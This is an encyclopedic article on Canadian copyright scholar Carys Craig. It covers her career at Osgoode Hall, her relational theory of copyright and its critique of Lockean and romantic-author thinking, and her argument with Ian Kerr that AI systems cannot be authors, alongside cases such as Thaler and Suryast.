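# Carys Craig: career, relational theory of copyright and work on artificial intelligence

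## Education and career at Osgoode Hall Law School

Carys Craig is a law professor who writes about copyright. She has taught since 2002 at Osgoode Hall Law School, the law faculty of York University in Toronto, and directs IP Osgoode, the school's programme on intellectual property and technology. In a 2011 book she argued that copyright should be judged by the relations between people who communicate, rather than as ownership of a thing. The Supreme Court of Canada has cited her work in several leading rulings. She has since applied her theory to artificial intelligence, partly in work with the law professor Ian Kerr.

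Lawyers and policymakers now consult Craig mostly on two questions. The first is whether developers infringe copyright when they train AI systems on huge collections of text and images. Much of this material is under copyright, and developers often use it without asking the owners. The second is whether anyone can own a picture or song that an AI system produces. In an interview for Osgoode Hall Law School's *Carys Craig contends copyright could 'make or break' AI*, she described copyright as "the thing that could make or break AI". She spoke on both questions in the Toronto Intellectual Property Group's *The AI-Copyright Trap* (2025), a talk that Toronto practitioners could count towards their professional training. She put her case to the House of Commons industry committee in *Addressing Opportunities, Risks, and Regulation of AI in Canada's Strategic Industries* (2026). The government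 has been slow to commit itself. Canada's AI strategy does not mention copyright in its 50 pages, as Global News reported in *Canada's AI strategy doesn't mention copyright. Ottawa says 'stay tuned'* (2026), although the minister for AI had promised the summer before that the government would deal with it.

### From Edinburgh to the Napster disputes

Craig earned a first-class LLB, the undergraduate law degree, at the University of Edinburgh. She specialised in legal theory, international law and contract law, and spent one year of the degree at McGill University in Montreal, according to Expertise Finder, a directory of academics. In a December 2023 Canadian Bar Association podcast interview, *Carys Craig on generative AI and the dangers of the copyright trap*, she recalled that intellectual property in her LLB was "just a little piece of the commercial law course", which the class got through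 quickly. She then completed a master's degree (LLM) at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, and a doctorate in law (SJD) at the University of Toronto.

By then the subject had grown. Napster, which started in 1999, let people copy songs directly from one another's computers, and lawsuits from record companies shut it down within about two years. Some commentators doubted that copyright could survive the internet. According to Craig, there was a push in Ontario to recruit graduate students to study the problem. The Centre for Innovation Law and Policy, based in Toronto's law faculty, recruited a large group of master's and doctoral students and funded them generously. Craig held one of its fellowships. Law schools suddenly needed a new generation of teachers in the field, and Osgoode hired her in the second year of her doctorate.

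Craig was also studying feminist theory and international law, and at one point she asked people at Toronto whether she should move her graduate work in that direction. They told her firmly to stay with intellectual property, because that was where the interest would be. She says she got her start by being in the right place at the right time.

Luck played a larger part in Craig's appointment than in the direction of her research. She could have used her graduate funding to design stronger protection for the music industry, but her dissertation, *Putting the Community in Communication*, used critical legal and social theory to question the central assumptions of copyright doctrine. Feminist theory, for which she had nearly left the field, became one of her tools. She also won the David Watson Memorial Award in 2004–05 for an article in the *Queen's Law Journal*, so other scholars were paying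 attention to her work well before the book.

Those years left Craig with a settled view of how copyright responds to new technology. Many people expected file sharing to make copyright unworkable, which she now calls somewhat naive. In her account, copyright instead expanded to cover valuable new activities and protect established companies, and lawmakers wrote the rules for the internet too early, with the dominant cultural industries of the day taking part. She thinks copyright expands this way with every new technology and expects the same with AI. Record labels, which had watched Napster's users copy whole catalogues for free, would say the law was catching up with mass copying. Craig's training during the dispute over file sharing helps explain her reluctance to see anyone legislate quickly for AI.

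### Posts and awards

At Osgoode, Craig teaches copyright, trademark and international intellectual property law, as well as seminars on intellectual property theory and on copyright in the digital era. She teaches graduate students and students on the JD, the degree that leads to legal practice in Canada. The school's student society, the Legal & Literary Society, gave her its award for excellence in teaching, and in 2015 she received York's President's University-Wide Teaching Award. She has co-edited casebooks, which are collections of rulings with commentary, on copyright (2013) and trademarks (2014).

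Besides teaching, Craig was a founding member of IP Osgoode, which her colleague Giuseppina D'Agostino started in 2008. In 2009 she became academic director of the school's professional LLM in intellectual property, a master's degree that lawyers can take while they practise. She oversees what the programme teaches and who teaches it; the faculty includes judges and senior practitioners as well as academics. She directs the programme with Martin Kratz, a retired technology lawyer, according to Osgoode Professional Development's *Intellectual Property Law Faculty*.

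From 2014 to 2017 Craig was associate dean for research and institutional relations at Osgoode Hall Law School, a post that involves supporting colleagues' research and promoting it outside the school. At the end of that term, in 2017, the Institute of International Education, an American organisation that runs exchange programmes, gave her its Outstanding Service Award. When she returned to the post in 2023, she told the school that legal research needs its own measures of success, such as whether it influences lawmakers and judges, and that she wanted students to feel part of the research community.

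Craig returned to the University of Edinburgh in 2018 as a visiting scholar on a MacCormick Research Fellowship. The university has a recording from her fellowship in which she and Smita Kheria, who teaches law there, discuss fair dealing, freedom of expression and whether works by AI need intellectual property rights at all. The conversation took place about four years before ChatGPT made machine authorship a popular question.

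Craig was editor-in-chief of the *Osgoode Hall Law Journal* from 2020 to 2024, according to *Carys Craig*, a speaker biography from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In January 2023 she succeeded D'Agostino to become the second director of IP Osgoode, as York University announced in *Carys Craig appointed director of IP Osgoode*. IP Osgoode is a programme for research on legal questions that involve both intellectual property and technology. As director, Craig leads this research and edits the programme's online publication, the IPilogue.

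Craig's second associate deanship began the same year, so for a time she was running the school's research office, IP Osgoode, the professional LLM and the journal at once. She was still an associate professor when she wrote *A Message from IP Osgoode's New Director, Prof. Carys Craig*, and had become a full professor by May 2025.

As of late 2026, Craig is a professor at Osgoode, director of IP Osgoode and academic director of the professional LLM. She is no longer associate dean. Osgoode Hall Law School's undated faculty profile, *Carys J. Craig*, says she "recently served" in that role, but the same phrase appears in Queen's University's *Craig Bio*, an older biography that treats a 2019 book chapter as recent, where it can only mean her first term. IP Osgoode's *Director* is a better guide because it dates both terms, 2014–17 and 2023–25. Consistent with those dates, the Toronto Intellectual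 Property Group billed her as associate dean in May 2025, and Osgoode Hall Law School's staff directory of November 2026, *Contact*, lists her only as "Professor" but lists two colleagues as associate deans.

The evidence for the two directorships is slightly older. Craig appeared before the Commons committee as director of IP Osgoode in March 2026, and IP Osgoode referred to her by both titles when she co-organised a conference in September 2025. There is no sign that either appointment has ended since.

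### The copyright rules behind the arguments

Copyright protects original expression. In Canada, a work is original if its author used some skill and judgment to make it, which is a low bar. Copyright covers the particular words, notes or lines the author chose. It doesn't cover ideas, facts or style, so anyone may write about a school for wizards, or in short sentences like Hemingway's, without permission.

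The author is usually the first owner of copyright, but can sign it over to someone else in what lawyers call an assignment. Publishers often require one, so the party who sues over copying may not be the person who wrote the book. Craig told the Canadian Bar Association that authors typically lose control of their work this way and rarely get its full value in return.

Copying part of a work can infringe copyright. Canada's Copyright Act gives the owner the sole right to reproduce the work or any "substantial part" of it, and courts decide whether a part is substantial more by its quality than its quantity. A short passage can be enough if it contains a good deal of the author's skill and judgment.

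Even substantial copying may be lawful under the rule of fair dealing, which works in two steps. First, the copying must serve a purpose on the statutory list: research, private study, education, parody, satire, criticism, review or news reporting. Then it must be fair. As Craig explained to CAUT, the Canadian Association of University Teachers, that depends on

- the purpose and character of the use;
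- the nature of the work;
- how much of it the person used;
- whether there were alternatives;
- the effect on the work and its market value.

The leading case is *CCH Canadian v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), the subject of a conference that Craig helped to organise in 2025. Legal publishers had sued the law society because its library photocopied rulings and other legal texts for lawyers on request. The Supreme Court of Canada sided with the library. It held that fair dealing is a user's right, not merely an exception to the owner's rights, and should be interpreted generously. A person who relies on it in court must still prove that the copying was fair.

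The American counterpart, fair use, has no closed list of purposes. Craig has argued that the Canadian rule shouldn't have one either, but she told CAUT that the difference matters less and less because the Supreme Court of Canada reads the listed purposes broadly. For AI, the most important of these purposes is "research". If it covers a company's computer analysis of millions of works, a developer passes the first step, and the question becomes whether the use is fair.

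## The relational theory of copyright

In *CCH* the Supreme Court of Canada defended users' rights as one side of a balance between the public and copyright owners. Craig thinks that describing copyright as a balance concedes too much to owners, because it assumes they have a prior claim that the public must outweigh. In her relational theory, copyright exists to help people communicate, and owners should have control only as far as it serves that end. She began in 2002 by attacking the belief that authors own their works by natural right. In 2011 she set out her own account of what authors do.

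### The case against Locke

In his theory of property, published in 1690, the English philosopher John Locke starts from a world that God gave to everyone in common. He argues that each person owns their own body, and therefore their labour. Someone who gathers acorns from the common has mixed their labour with them, so the acorns belong to the gatherer, and anyone who takes them is taking another person's work. But the gatherer must leave "enough, and as good" for others, and must not take more than they can use before it spoils.

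Eighteenth-century advocates of copyright as a natural right borrowed this reasoning, according to *Locke's Second Treatise on Government*, a commentary in the Primary Sources on Copyright archive. On their view, a novel is the product of the novelist's mental labour, and anyone who copies it benefits from work they didn't do. The House of Lords ruled in 1774 that authors had only the rights that the copyright statute gave them, but judges continued to use Lockean language. In *Walter v. Lane* (1900), the Lords recognised copyright in newspaper reporters' word-for-word record of speeches, so that nobody else could profit from the reporters' labour. Gordon's *A Property Right in Self-Expression* (1993) points out that the US Supreme Court cited Locke as recently as 1984.

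In *Locke, Labour, and Limiting the Author's Right*, Craig (2002) argued that copyright doesn't fit Locke's theory, and that courts shouldn't use the theory even if copyright did fit it. She later developed the argument into a chapter of her book.

Lockeans usually assume that copyright easily meets the first condition, because singing a song doesn't use it up and the supply of possible songs is endless. In *Copyright, Communication and Culture* (2011), Craig answers that songs aren't interchangeable as acorns are. A composer who wants to respond to a particular melody can't do so by using a different one. A Lockean can say that the composer is no worse off than if nobody had written the melody. Craig thinks this is the wrong comparison, because the melody is now part of the world the composer lives in. Her reply works only if people have some claim to take part in culture as well as to enjoy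 it, which she has to establish in the rest of her theory.

Locke's ban on waste also makes copyright harder to justify. An owner who keeps a manuscript in a drawer wastes it, and an owner who charges for a text that more people could read at no cost to anyone arguably does too. It is also unclear how much authors have earned by their labour. At most they have earned the value they added, and no one can separate what a novelist added from the inherited language, plots and genres. Craig also takes up a point from the libertarian writer Tom Palmer. If I own a piano, I can stop you from playing it, but if I own the copyright in a tune, I can stop you from performing it on your own piano, which is an odd result for a theory that starts from each person's ownership of themselves.

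Craig's larger worry is the effect of Lockean language in court. A judge who starts from the author's ownership will see every unlicensed use as an intrusion that the user must justify, whereas one who starts from the public's interest in the making and sharing of works will expect the owner to justify control. She quotes the statement "ownership is ownership is ownership" from a Canadian government report that compared copyright owners to landowners. On that view, a limited right that Parliament created for a purpose becomes something like title to land, and fair dealing and the public domain become gaps in the owner's control. Any public benefit from copyright is then, in Craig's phrase, "a fortunate by-product of private entitlement".

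### The romantic author

Locke's argument is easier to believe if one person made the work alone. Craig calls this figure the romantic author, a lone genius who creates from nothing, and argues that the idea is fairly new. Before the eighteenth century, readers admired writers who imitated the great poets well. The literary historian Martha Woodmansee traced the change partly to German writers who couldn't live by their writing and therefore had a financial reason to present it as the product of unique genius. English booksellers also found the figure useful, because a plea for a deserving writer sounded better than one for the book trade.

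Copyright has a low threshold, so it covers business letters and holiday photos as well as works of genius. Craig accepts this, but thinks the romantic picture of the author matters after a work has qualified. In her view, once lawyers call someone an author, strong protection seems deserved and anyone who reuses the work looks like a parasite.

The American legal scholar Mark Lemley had objected to an earlier version of this argument, by James Boyle, because intellectual property law mostly favours corporations, which do not fit the image of the romantic genius. Craig replies that corporations benefit from that image too. Record companies campaigned against file sharing in the name of struggling artists, although the companies usually held the rights. Her reply explains the lobbying better than the law, since a rich industry might have won the same rules with a different argument.

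Craig connects the romantic author with what the political theorist C.B. Macpherson called possessive individualism, the belief that people own themselves and their abilities and owe society nothing for them. If that were true, whatever a writer produced would be the writer's alone, and the rest of society would be involved only later, when people bought or stole the work.

### Authorship as conversation

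Literary critics had attacked the romantic author long before Craig did. In 1968 Roland Barthes announced the author's death and described a text as a tissue of quotations. Craig can't go that far, because without authors copyright law would have nobody to give rights to and no way to tell a new work from the material it borrows.

Feminist theorists had met a similar difficulty. Many of them rejected liberal theory's self-sufficient individual, who seems to have no family or community. But if society forms people entirely, a woman raised in a sexist culture has no independent basis for criticising it. Craig adopts the answer of relational feminists such as the legal theorist Jennifer Nedelsky, who hold that people become able to run their own lives through relationships, such as those with parents and teachers. On this view, dependence on others is a condition of autonomy. Nedelsky also treats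 rights as means of arranging relationships. For Craig, then, copyright determines who may speak freely, who must ask permission and who gets paid.

She takes the other half of her account from the Russian critic Mikhail Bakhtin, as feminist scholars had reworked him. For Bakhtin, every utterance answers earlier ones and anticipates a listener. Dialogic authorship applies this to creative work. An author picks up words, forms and stories that others have used, does something with them from a particular place in life, and addresses the result to an audience. The work is still the author's own, because someone else would have answered differently. (Craig later used this account to argue that a machine can't be an author.)

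This description of how people write doesn't by itself show that the law should let them borrow more. A builder also depends on other people's bricks, but pays for them. To justify more borrowing, Craig explains why a society should care about having works, which economists don't do when they defend copyright as an incentive to produce them. She argues that people form themselves and their communities by talking with one another, so the law should help as many of them as possible to join in. A reader could accept everything she takes from Bakhtin but reject that aim and still favour strong copyright.

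### Originality, parody and free expression

The test of skill and judgment dates from *CCH*. Before that, Canadian judges disagreed about whether hard work alone was enough for copyright. Craig welcomes the test because it drops the reward for labour without requiring genius, but she wants judges applying it to compare the plaintiff's and defendant's works from the start. Normally a court considers what the defendant added only at the end, when it reaches fair dealing.

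Her example is Shepard Fairey's "Hope" poster from Barack Obama's 2008 campaign, which Fairey based on an Associated Press photograph. She regards the photograph as a competent, conventional news picture with just enough skill and judgment to qualify for copyright. The poster turned it into a political message that millions of people recognised. Under her approach, a court would consider that difference when deciding whether the poster was a copy at all. No court ruled on the point, because Fairey and the Associated Press settled in 2011.

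A Canadian parody case shows more clearly how far the property and relational views can diverge. In the 1990s, a union trying to organise workers at Michelin's tyre plants handed out leaflets showing the company's cheerful mascot, the Michelin Man, about to stamp on a worker. Michelin sued for infringement.

The Federal Court ruled for Michelin, treating copyright as property. Michelin owned the mascot, and the union had copied a substantial part of it. The judge read fair dealing narrowly because he saw it as an exception to the owner's rights. The statute mentioned criticism but not parody, and he refused to treat parody as a kind of criticism. He also held that freedom of expression gave the union no right to use someone else's private property.

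On the relational view, a court would first consider how the drawing was used to communicate. Michelin used the mascot to present itself to the public as friendly. The union replied with its own drawing of the mascot, and its point depended on readers recognising the original. Parody is an old form of criticism, so the leaflet had a permitted purpose. Michelin was also unlikely to lose a sale or licence, because nobody wanted the leaflet as a substitute for the mascot. On this view, the union should have won. A rival tyre company that copied the mascot to brighten its own brochures would have a much weaker case, because it would be using Michelin's drawing to avoid making its own.

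Craig contrasts the ruling with the US Supreme Court's 1994 decision on 2 Live Crew's rap version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". The American judges saw the purpose of copyright as progress in knowledge and the arts, and held that even a commercial parody could be fair use. The Michelin judge saw its purpose as protecting authors. Craig thinks this difference affected the outcomes more than the wording of the two statutes did.

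Canada has since tested part of that claim. Parliament added parody and satire to the list of permitted purposes in 2012, but in 2017 the Federal Court ruled against a passenger whose website mocked United Airlines, accepting that the site was a parody but finding the copying unfair. Adding parody to the list was evidently not enough to protect the site, though the open, American-style defence that Craig prefers would also have left the judge to decide whether the copying was fair.

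Her view of free expression follows from the same reasoning. Craig sees copyright and free speech as serving one purpose, because a society protects both to keep people talking to one another, whereas lawyers often describe them as competing interests that courts must balance. A court that uses copyright to silence a reply therefore defeats copyright's own aim. The Michelin judge's answer to the union also loses its force, since the "property" in question is itself a legal rule about who may say what.

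Craig also draws on the phrase "users' rights" to argue that if fair dealing is a right in the full sense, copyright owners have a duty to respect it, and the law shouldn't help them lock users out. A mere liberty would impose no such duty, so an owner could lawfully defeat it with a digital lock that prevents all copying.

### Technological neutrality

Digital equipment copies things constantly, often without anyone noticing, so a right over copying grows as technology changes even if nobody amends the statute. Canadian courts try to deal with this through the principle of technological neutrality. In the formal version of the principle, judges apply the same rule to every device, so they treat a copy on a server like a copy on tape. Since 2013, Craig has defended a substantive version, in which judges ask whether the law still leaves owners and users with the same balance of rights as before.

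The two versions came into conflict in *CBC v. SODRAC* (2015). The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC), the public broadcaster, already paid to put music into its programmes and to broadcast it. Its digital systems made further copies as staff prepared the programmes for air. SODRAC, which licenses the copying of music on behalf of composers and publishers, wanted payment for those copies too.

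The majority agreed that the copies counted as reproductions under the Copyright Act. Parliament had written narrow exceptions for some temporary copies made by broadcasters, which it would hardly have needed if such copies fell outside the Act. The majority held that neutrality was relevant only to setting the price, and sent that question back to the Copyright Board, the tribunal that fixes royalties. Justice Abella dissented, arguing that the copies were by-products of broadcasting with no separate purpose and that charging for them penalised the CBC for modernising its equipment.

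Craig sides with Abella, because viewers received the same programme as before and composers had no new audience to be paid for. The wording of the Act better supports the majority, however, and Craig's position requires judges to interpret "reproduce" according to what a copy is for. The Supreme Court has since moved somewhat closer to her view. In *SOCAN v. ESA* (2022) it refused to let owners collect an extra fee for making a song available online before someone streamed or downloaded it, and stressed what the user receives over the technical means of delivery, but it did not overturn *SODRAC*. The question of how to treat intermediate copies has come up again with AI training.

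### Craig in the Supreme Court's judgments

The Court first cited Craig in *CCH*, where it referred to her article on Locke and work by the American scholar Jessica Litman to explain that rewarding mere industriousness would favour authors at the expense of the public domain. In *SOCAN v. Bell* (2012), which concerned whether song previews could count as research, it used her phrase about the "fortunate by-product" to describe the author-centred approach that Canadian law had left behind. It used the phrase again in *York University v. Access Copyright* (2021), where it criticised the lower courts for judging the university's copying without enough regard for the students who used the copies. Abella, dissenting in *SODRAC*, drew on Craig's work on technological neutrality.

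These citations show that the Court found Craig's criticism of Locke useful, but not that it accepted her relational theory. The Court still describes copyright as a balance that includes a just reward for the creator, language Craig wanted it to give up.

### Objections

Charlotte Waelde, who reviewed the book for the *Journal of Media Law*, had worried about its reliance on feminist scholarship but found that it blended well into the argument. Despite some reservations, she called the case persuasive. Craig disagrees more sharply with scholars who think authors have natural rights.

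Some readers of Locke share Craig's wish to limit copyright. Gordon reads Locke as giving creators property only if it doesn't harm other people's equal ability to create and to draw on the existing culture. Lior Zemer (2006) finds a role in Locke's theory for the public as a contributor to every work. *Lockean Copyright and Fair Use* (2005) is also an attempt to make room for users within that theory. If these readings are right, Craig has rejected a natural right that would have protected the public quite well.

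Craig concedes that Locke could be read this way. She replies that it is copyright owners who invoke Locke in court, that judges apply his argument about labour but overlook its conditions, and that anyone who wants to limit copyright for the public's sake should argue for those limits directly. This is a sensible point about tactics, but it doesn't show that Gordon is wrong about what authors deserve.

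Abraham Drassinower, a Toronto law professor whom Craig thanks in her book, defends the author's claim from a position closer to hers. In *What's Wrong with Copying?* (2015), he agrees that a work is an act of communication, but concludes that publishing someone's words without consent makes that person speak. Craig could answer that Canadian law already protects an author's personal tie to a work through moral rights, which authors can waive but can't sell. The economic rights that a record label buys can hardly rest on the author's voice. Private writing is harder for her to account for. Publishing a stranger's diary may well enrich the public conversation, but it still wrongs the diarist. Craig can say that people write less freely when they can't keep a diary private, but that makes the wrong depend on its effects on everyone else, and I doubt many diarists would accept that.

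The theory may also give judges too little guidance. In the "Hope" case, a court would have to decide which picture contributed more, and copyright judges have traditionally tried not to act as critics. Other scholars have proposed formal grades of originality, each with different rights. Craig rejects fixed grades because a work's originality depends on what one compares it with. A photographer might have to sue to find out whether an artist owes a licence fee.

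Her best reply is that copyright is already vague. Nobody can say in advance what a "substantial part" is, and with the fairness factors in *CCH*, judges at least know what to look at. Canada's older, stricter approach was more predictable mainly because users regularly lost. This is a good defence of flexible fair dealing, but it is a weaker defence of comparing originality, for which she offers no similar list of factors. American judges have trouble even with a list. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled seven to two that the Andy Warhol Foundation did not make fair use of a photograph of Prince when it licensed Warhol's portrait based on it to a magazine. Both sides said they were protecting creativity, but the majority stressed that both pictures served to illustrate magazine stories about Prince, while the dissenters stressed what Warhol had added.

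## Why Craig and Kerr argue that AI cannot be an author

In her 2011 book, Craig described authors as people who take other people's words and do something new with them. Software that recombines text seems to fit at least part of that description. She addressed this difficulty with Ian Kerr, a University of Ottawa law professor who specialised in robots and AI.

In April 2019, Craig and Kerr took a draft of *Death of the AI Author* (2019) to We Robot, a conference on robots and the law, where the robot ethicist Kate Darling led the discussion of it. When Kerr (2019) posted an early draft on his website that June, he said that Craig was a friend he had hoped for years to write something with. Kerr died that August. The *Ottawa Law Review* published the article in 2021, and the University of Ottawa held an event to celebrate it as his last paper.

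### The argument in five steps

1. **Earlier writers had treated machine authorship as a question of degree.** Annemarie Bridy, an American law professor, argued that "all creativity is inherently algorithmic", so the law shouldn't see works by computers as very different from works by people. Brent Randall, then a law student at Ottawa, summarised her paper as a challenge to the assumption that authors are human. If Bridy is right, copyright needs only a modest adjustment to cover machine output, and the case for making it improves as the software does.

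2. **They were asking what an author does.** Craig and Kerr (2021), in *The Death of the AI Author*, say the question should be what an author is. If authorship means producing text that is new and surprising, each better model comes closer to it. They trace that test to the romantic author. Someone who imagines the author as a lone genius can easily put a lone machine in the same place. Someone who has given up the human genius has no reason to accept a mechanical one.

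3. **An author is a person communicating with other people.** This is dialogic authorship again, with more weight on its purpose. Craig and Kerr hold that people write, paint and compose as a way of becoming themselves and forming relationships, and they call this "the entire point of the practice".

4. **To call a machine an author is therefore a category mistake.** The philosopher Gilbert Ryle explained the term with a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. Showing the visitor more buildings wouldn't help. Craig and Kerr think a more capable model wouldn't help either, because a language model predicts text and isn't trying to tell anybody anything.

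5. **The output has no author, so nobody owns it.** It belongs in the public domain unless a legislature decides to treat someone as its author. In *The AI-Copyright Trap*, an article for the *Chicago-Kent Law Review*, Craig calls such a rule a legal fiction.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Human authors also recombine old material, as Craig often points out, so that can't be what distinguishes a novelist from a model. The difference has to be that the novelist is addressing someone. A lawyer who thinks copyright exists simply to get more works made could reject the argument at that step.

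Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo had reached much the same conclusion in 2019 with a less philosophical argument. They argued that an author both conceives a work and controls its execution, and that a computer only carries out instructions. Their test is easier for a judge to apply, but because it depends on what an author does, it might have to change if machines began to set their own projects. Craig and Kerr wanted an answer that would hold however machines developed.

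### AI-assisted work

Few artists leave all of the work to a machine. Craig told the Canadian Bar Association that existing law can deal with those who use AI for only part of it, because the Canadian test of skill and judgment applies to them as it does to anyone else. Someone who adds prompts repeatedly, chooses between results and keeps changing them is doing what the law normally recognises as creative work. But that person owns only the parts that came from their own skill and judgment, not those that the machine produced beyond their control.

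The picture *Suryast* shows how the division would work. Ankit Sahni, an intellectual property lawyer in New Delhi, made it with RAGHAV, an AI painting app that redraws one picture in the style of another. According to CIPPIC, a public interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa, Sahni supplied his own photograph of a sunset, Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, and a number that set how strongly to apply the style, and the app generated the picture from these inputs.

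On Craig's test, Sahni has copyright in his photograph because he decided where to stand and when to press the shutter. If his composition is still recognisable in *Suryast*, he can object to someone copying it from there. The Van Gogh is in the public domain, and putting it into the app doesn't make it his. Pairing a sunset with *The Starry Night* is only an idea, and the number he chose is a single setting. The app produced the brushstrokes, colours and textures. CIPPIC's *Memorandum of Fact and Law of the Applicant* points out that Sahni and the app's creator, Raghav Gupta, both gave evidence that the app performed the interpretation and that a user may not be able to control the result. A designer could therefore use the swirling paint in a picture of a harbour without asking Sahni, but would risk infringing his copyright by reprinting the whole image.

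Sahni would have a better claim if he had kept working on the picture. The US Copyright Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, made with the AI program Invoke, after its creator submitted a video of himself repeatedly selecting and replacing parts of the image. The office compared the process to collage, according to Canadian Lawyer's *AI-generated content and intellectual property protection in Canada*. A lawyer quoted in the same article says nobody would own a logo that came from a single prompt.

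*Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* falls between the two. Jason Allen wrote more than 600 prompts in the image generator Midjourney to make it, then edited the image in Photoshop. CIPPIC thinks it unclear whether that is enough in Canada. The US Copyright Office refused to register the picture unless Allen gave up any claim to the parts Midjourney had generated. Craig's remarks on repeated prompting suggest she would be more generous, although she accepts that there is still debate about the gap between what a user intends and what the generator produces. She can't rely on the number of prompts, because it may show persistence more than control.

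It is also hard to prove whether a person or an AI made a picture. Craig says that AI output looks the same as human work, so a court would have to examine how someone made the picture, and most people don't film themselves working. Someone who wants to own a picture made by AI can just not mention the AI.

### Abbott's case for protecting machine output

In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), Ryan Abbott argues that the law should protect AI-generated works. Abbott is a law professor at the University of Surrey and has represented Stephen Thaler, the computer scientist who brought the main American case on machine authorship. His general principle is "AI legal neutrality", which he explained in The Breaker's *AI challenges traditional concepts of human exceptionality* as judging behaviour the same way whether a human or a machine is responsible for it. One of his examples is that an employer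 who replaces a worker with a machine stops paying payroll tax, so the tax system favours automation even where the worker is better value.

Abbott argues that if the public benefits from a song, it shouldn't matter what composed it, and that copyright would encourage people to build and use machines that compose. A person or company would own the rights, not the machine, but the record would name the machine as author so that nobody took credit for work they hadn't done.

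Craig (2022) reviewed Abbott's book in *The Relational Robot*. She starts from the premise that law will help to decide whom AI displaces, and offers what her subtitle calls "a normative lens" for Abbott's neutrality. Craig (2021) had already applied her substantive version of technological neutrality to machine output in *The AI-Copyright Challenge*, a chapter for a handbook that Abbott edited. There she takes authorship and the public interest as the ends to preserve. On this view, a rule that gave people and machines the same reward would turn a law for encouraging authors into one for encouraging output, even though it would look even-handed.

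Abbott could accept all of that and still say that more songs are a good thing. Craig answers that a machine can produce songs at almost no cost, so nobody needs a monopoly to make it worth doing. She told the Commons committee in 2026 that new rights in AI output would be a misplaced incentive and would discourage human creativity, and she warned in an IP Osgoode article that they would encourage people "to mass-produce AI content". Recent experience supports her view that the incentive is unnecessary. American officials have refused copyright in purely machine-made pictures since before Midjourney opened to the public, and people have still generated them in enormous numbers.

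She also thinks the rule protects jobs, because Hollywood studios will keep human scriptwriters if that is the only way to own the scripts. This is plausible for a film that a studio wants to sell for decades, but less so for an advertising jingle that will run for a month, since the agency may not care whether anyone copies it. Craig concedes that people will probably use Midjourney if it saves them from paying a graphic artist.

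Abbott's worry about false credit is harder for Craig to answer. If copyright covers only human work, people have a reason to hide what a machine contributed. Craig suggests rules like those in trademark law, so that audiences who want human work aren't misled into paying for something else. Such rules would help buyers, but people willing to lie about authorship would have just as much reason to evade them.

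### Readers without a sender

Another objection comes from the literary theory that Craig used to criticize the idea of the romantic author. Barthes argued that readers, rather than authors, make the meaning of a text. If he is right, a poem that moves its readers has communicated something to them, whoever or whatever produced it.

Readers can respond this way. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found in 2024 that people who weren't poetry experts did slightly worse than chance at telling ChatGPT's poems from those of well-known poets, and rated ChatGPT's poems higher on most measures. But readers rated a poem lower when the researchers told them that a machine had written it. This fits what Craig told the Canadian Bar Association, that people look to works for what they reveal about the person "trying to communicate to us through them", and that they will go on wanting human authors.

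Craig accepts that AI output matters to people, and has called it a significant contribution to culture, but she argues that it has no author. A piece of driftwood can move someone who finds it on a beach, and it has no author either. Copyright needs a person to hold it, and the finder's feelings don't provide one. This seems a good answer on ownership. It gives less support to her claim that authorship happens between people, because a reader who is moved by a poem and then learns that AI generated it may reasonably feel that something passed between them and the text.

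### More capable machines

When Craig and Kerr presented their draft in 2019, the best-known language model was GPT-2, which tended to become incoherent after a few paragraphs. The models of 2026 can plan a long piece of writing, revise it after criticism, and remember what a user told them weeks earlier. An argument against machine authorship based on the poor quality of machine writing would no longer hold. Craig and Kerr can say that they predicted this improvement and that it does not affect their argument.

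Craig and Kerr have good grounds for saying that skill does not determine authorship. A forger may paint better than the artist, but that does not make the forger the author of the original. However, they also hold that people become selves through relationships, and some people now talk to an AI companion every day and may change how they live because of its answers. Craig and Kerr need to explain why these relationships do not make the AI a self.

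The obvious reason an AI cannot be an author is that it has no self to develop and nothing at stake in the conversation. That may well be true, but it is a claim about machines, and a future machine might make it false. Craig and Kerr instead present treating AI as an author as a mistake about the nature of authorship, which no advance in AI could correct. It would be safer to say that better writing by AI could not correct it. If a society came to regard an AI system as one of its members, it would have to reconsider authorship and much else. Craig and Kerr partly allow for this when they say that their question goes beyond copyright to the place of robots in human relations.

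### The law in late 2026

In the United States, Thaler tried to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing his Creativity Machine as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and its review board upheld the refusal in February 2022, as BarTalk's *The Law of Ownership* (2022) reported. Thaler sued and lost in 2023. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case a year later.

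In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the appeals court reached the result Craig wants, but it relied on the statute and did not discuss authorship as dialogue. American copyright belongs to the author from the start, usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and passes to heirs, and a machine can't own property, die or have children. The court left open whether future machines could be authors, which Craig and Kerr had tried to rule out. The judges mentioned Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and said Congress could deal with creative machines of that kind when they arrived. They also did not decide whether Thaler himself could be the author, because he had raised the point too late.

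Canadian courts have not yet ruled on whether an AI can be an author. In December 2021, Canada's copyright office registered the picture *Suryast* with Sahni and RAGHAV as co-authors, through an online system that issues certificates instantly without checking anything. The certificate still matters because a court presumes that a registered work has copyright until someone proves otherwise. CIPPIC asked the Federal Court in July 2024 to correct the register. India also registered the picture but later issued a notice withdrawing the registration, and the United States refused to register it.

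Sahni argues that he and the app each made a distinct contribution, and that Canadian law already accepts a company as the "maker" of a film. CIPPIC answers that only humans can be authors. It reasons, much as Craig and Kerr do, that an AI application is not an author because it can't perform the act that justifies copyright, not "merely because" it isn't human.

 That would be the nearest any court has come to adopting their argument, if the judge accepts it.

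The judge may not need to decide that question, because CIPPIC also argues that *Suryast* shows too little skill and judgment, which would be enough to decide the case. Sahni wants the court to consider only whether the office properly issued the certificate. CIPPIC must also persuade the court that it is entitled to bring the challenge. The case was still undecided in July 2026, when Music Publishers Canada (2026) filed submissions as an intervener. The organization agrees that only a human can be an author, but it wants courts to judge each AI-assisted work on its facts. Its members would own many of the songs that qualified for copyright under that approach.

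British law contains the legal fiction that Craig and Kerr allow for. If a computer-generated work has no human author, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary" for its creation as the author. Copyright then lasts 50 years from the year the work was made. The Act therefore grants copyright in such works without treating the machine as an author, which is consistent with Craig and Kerr's position.

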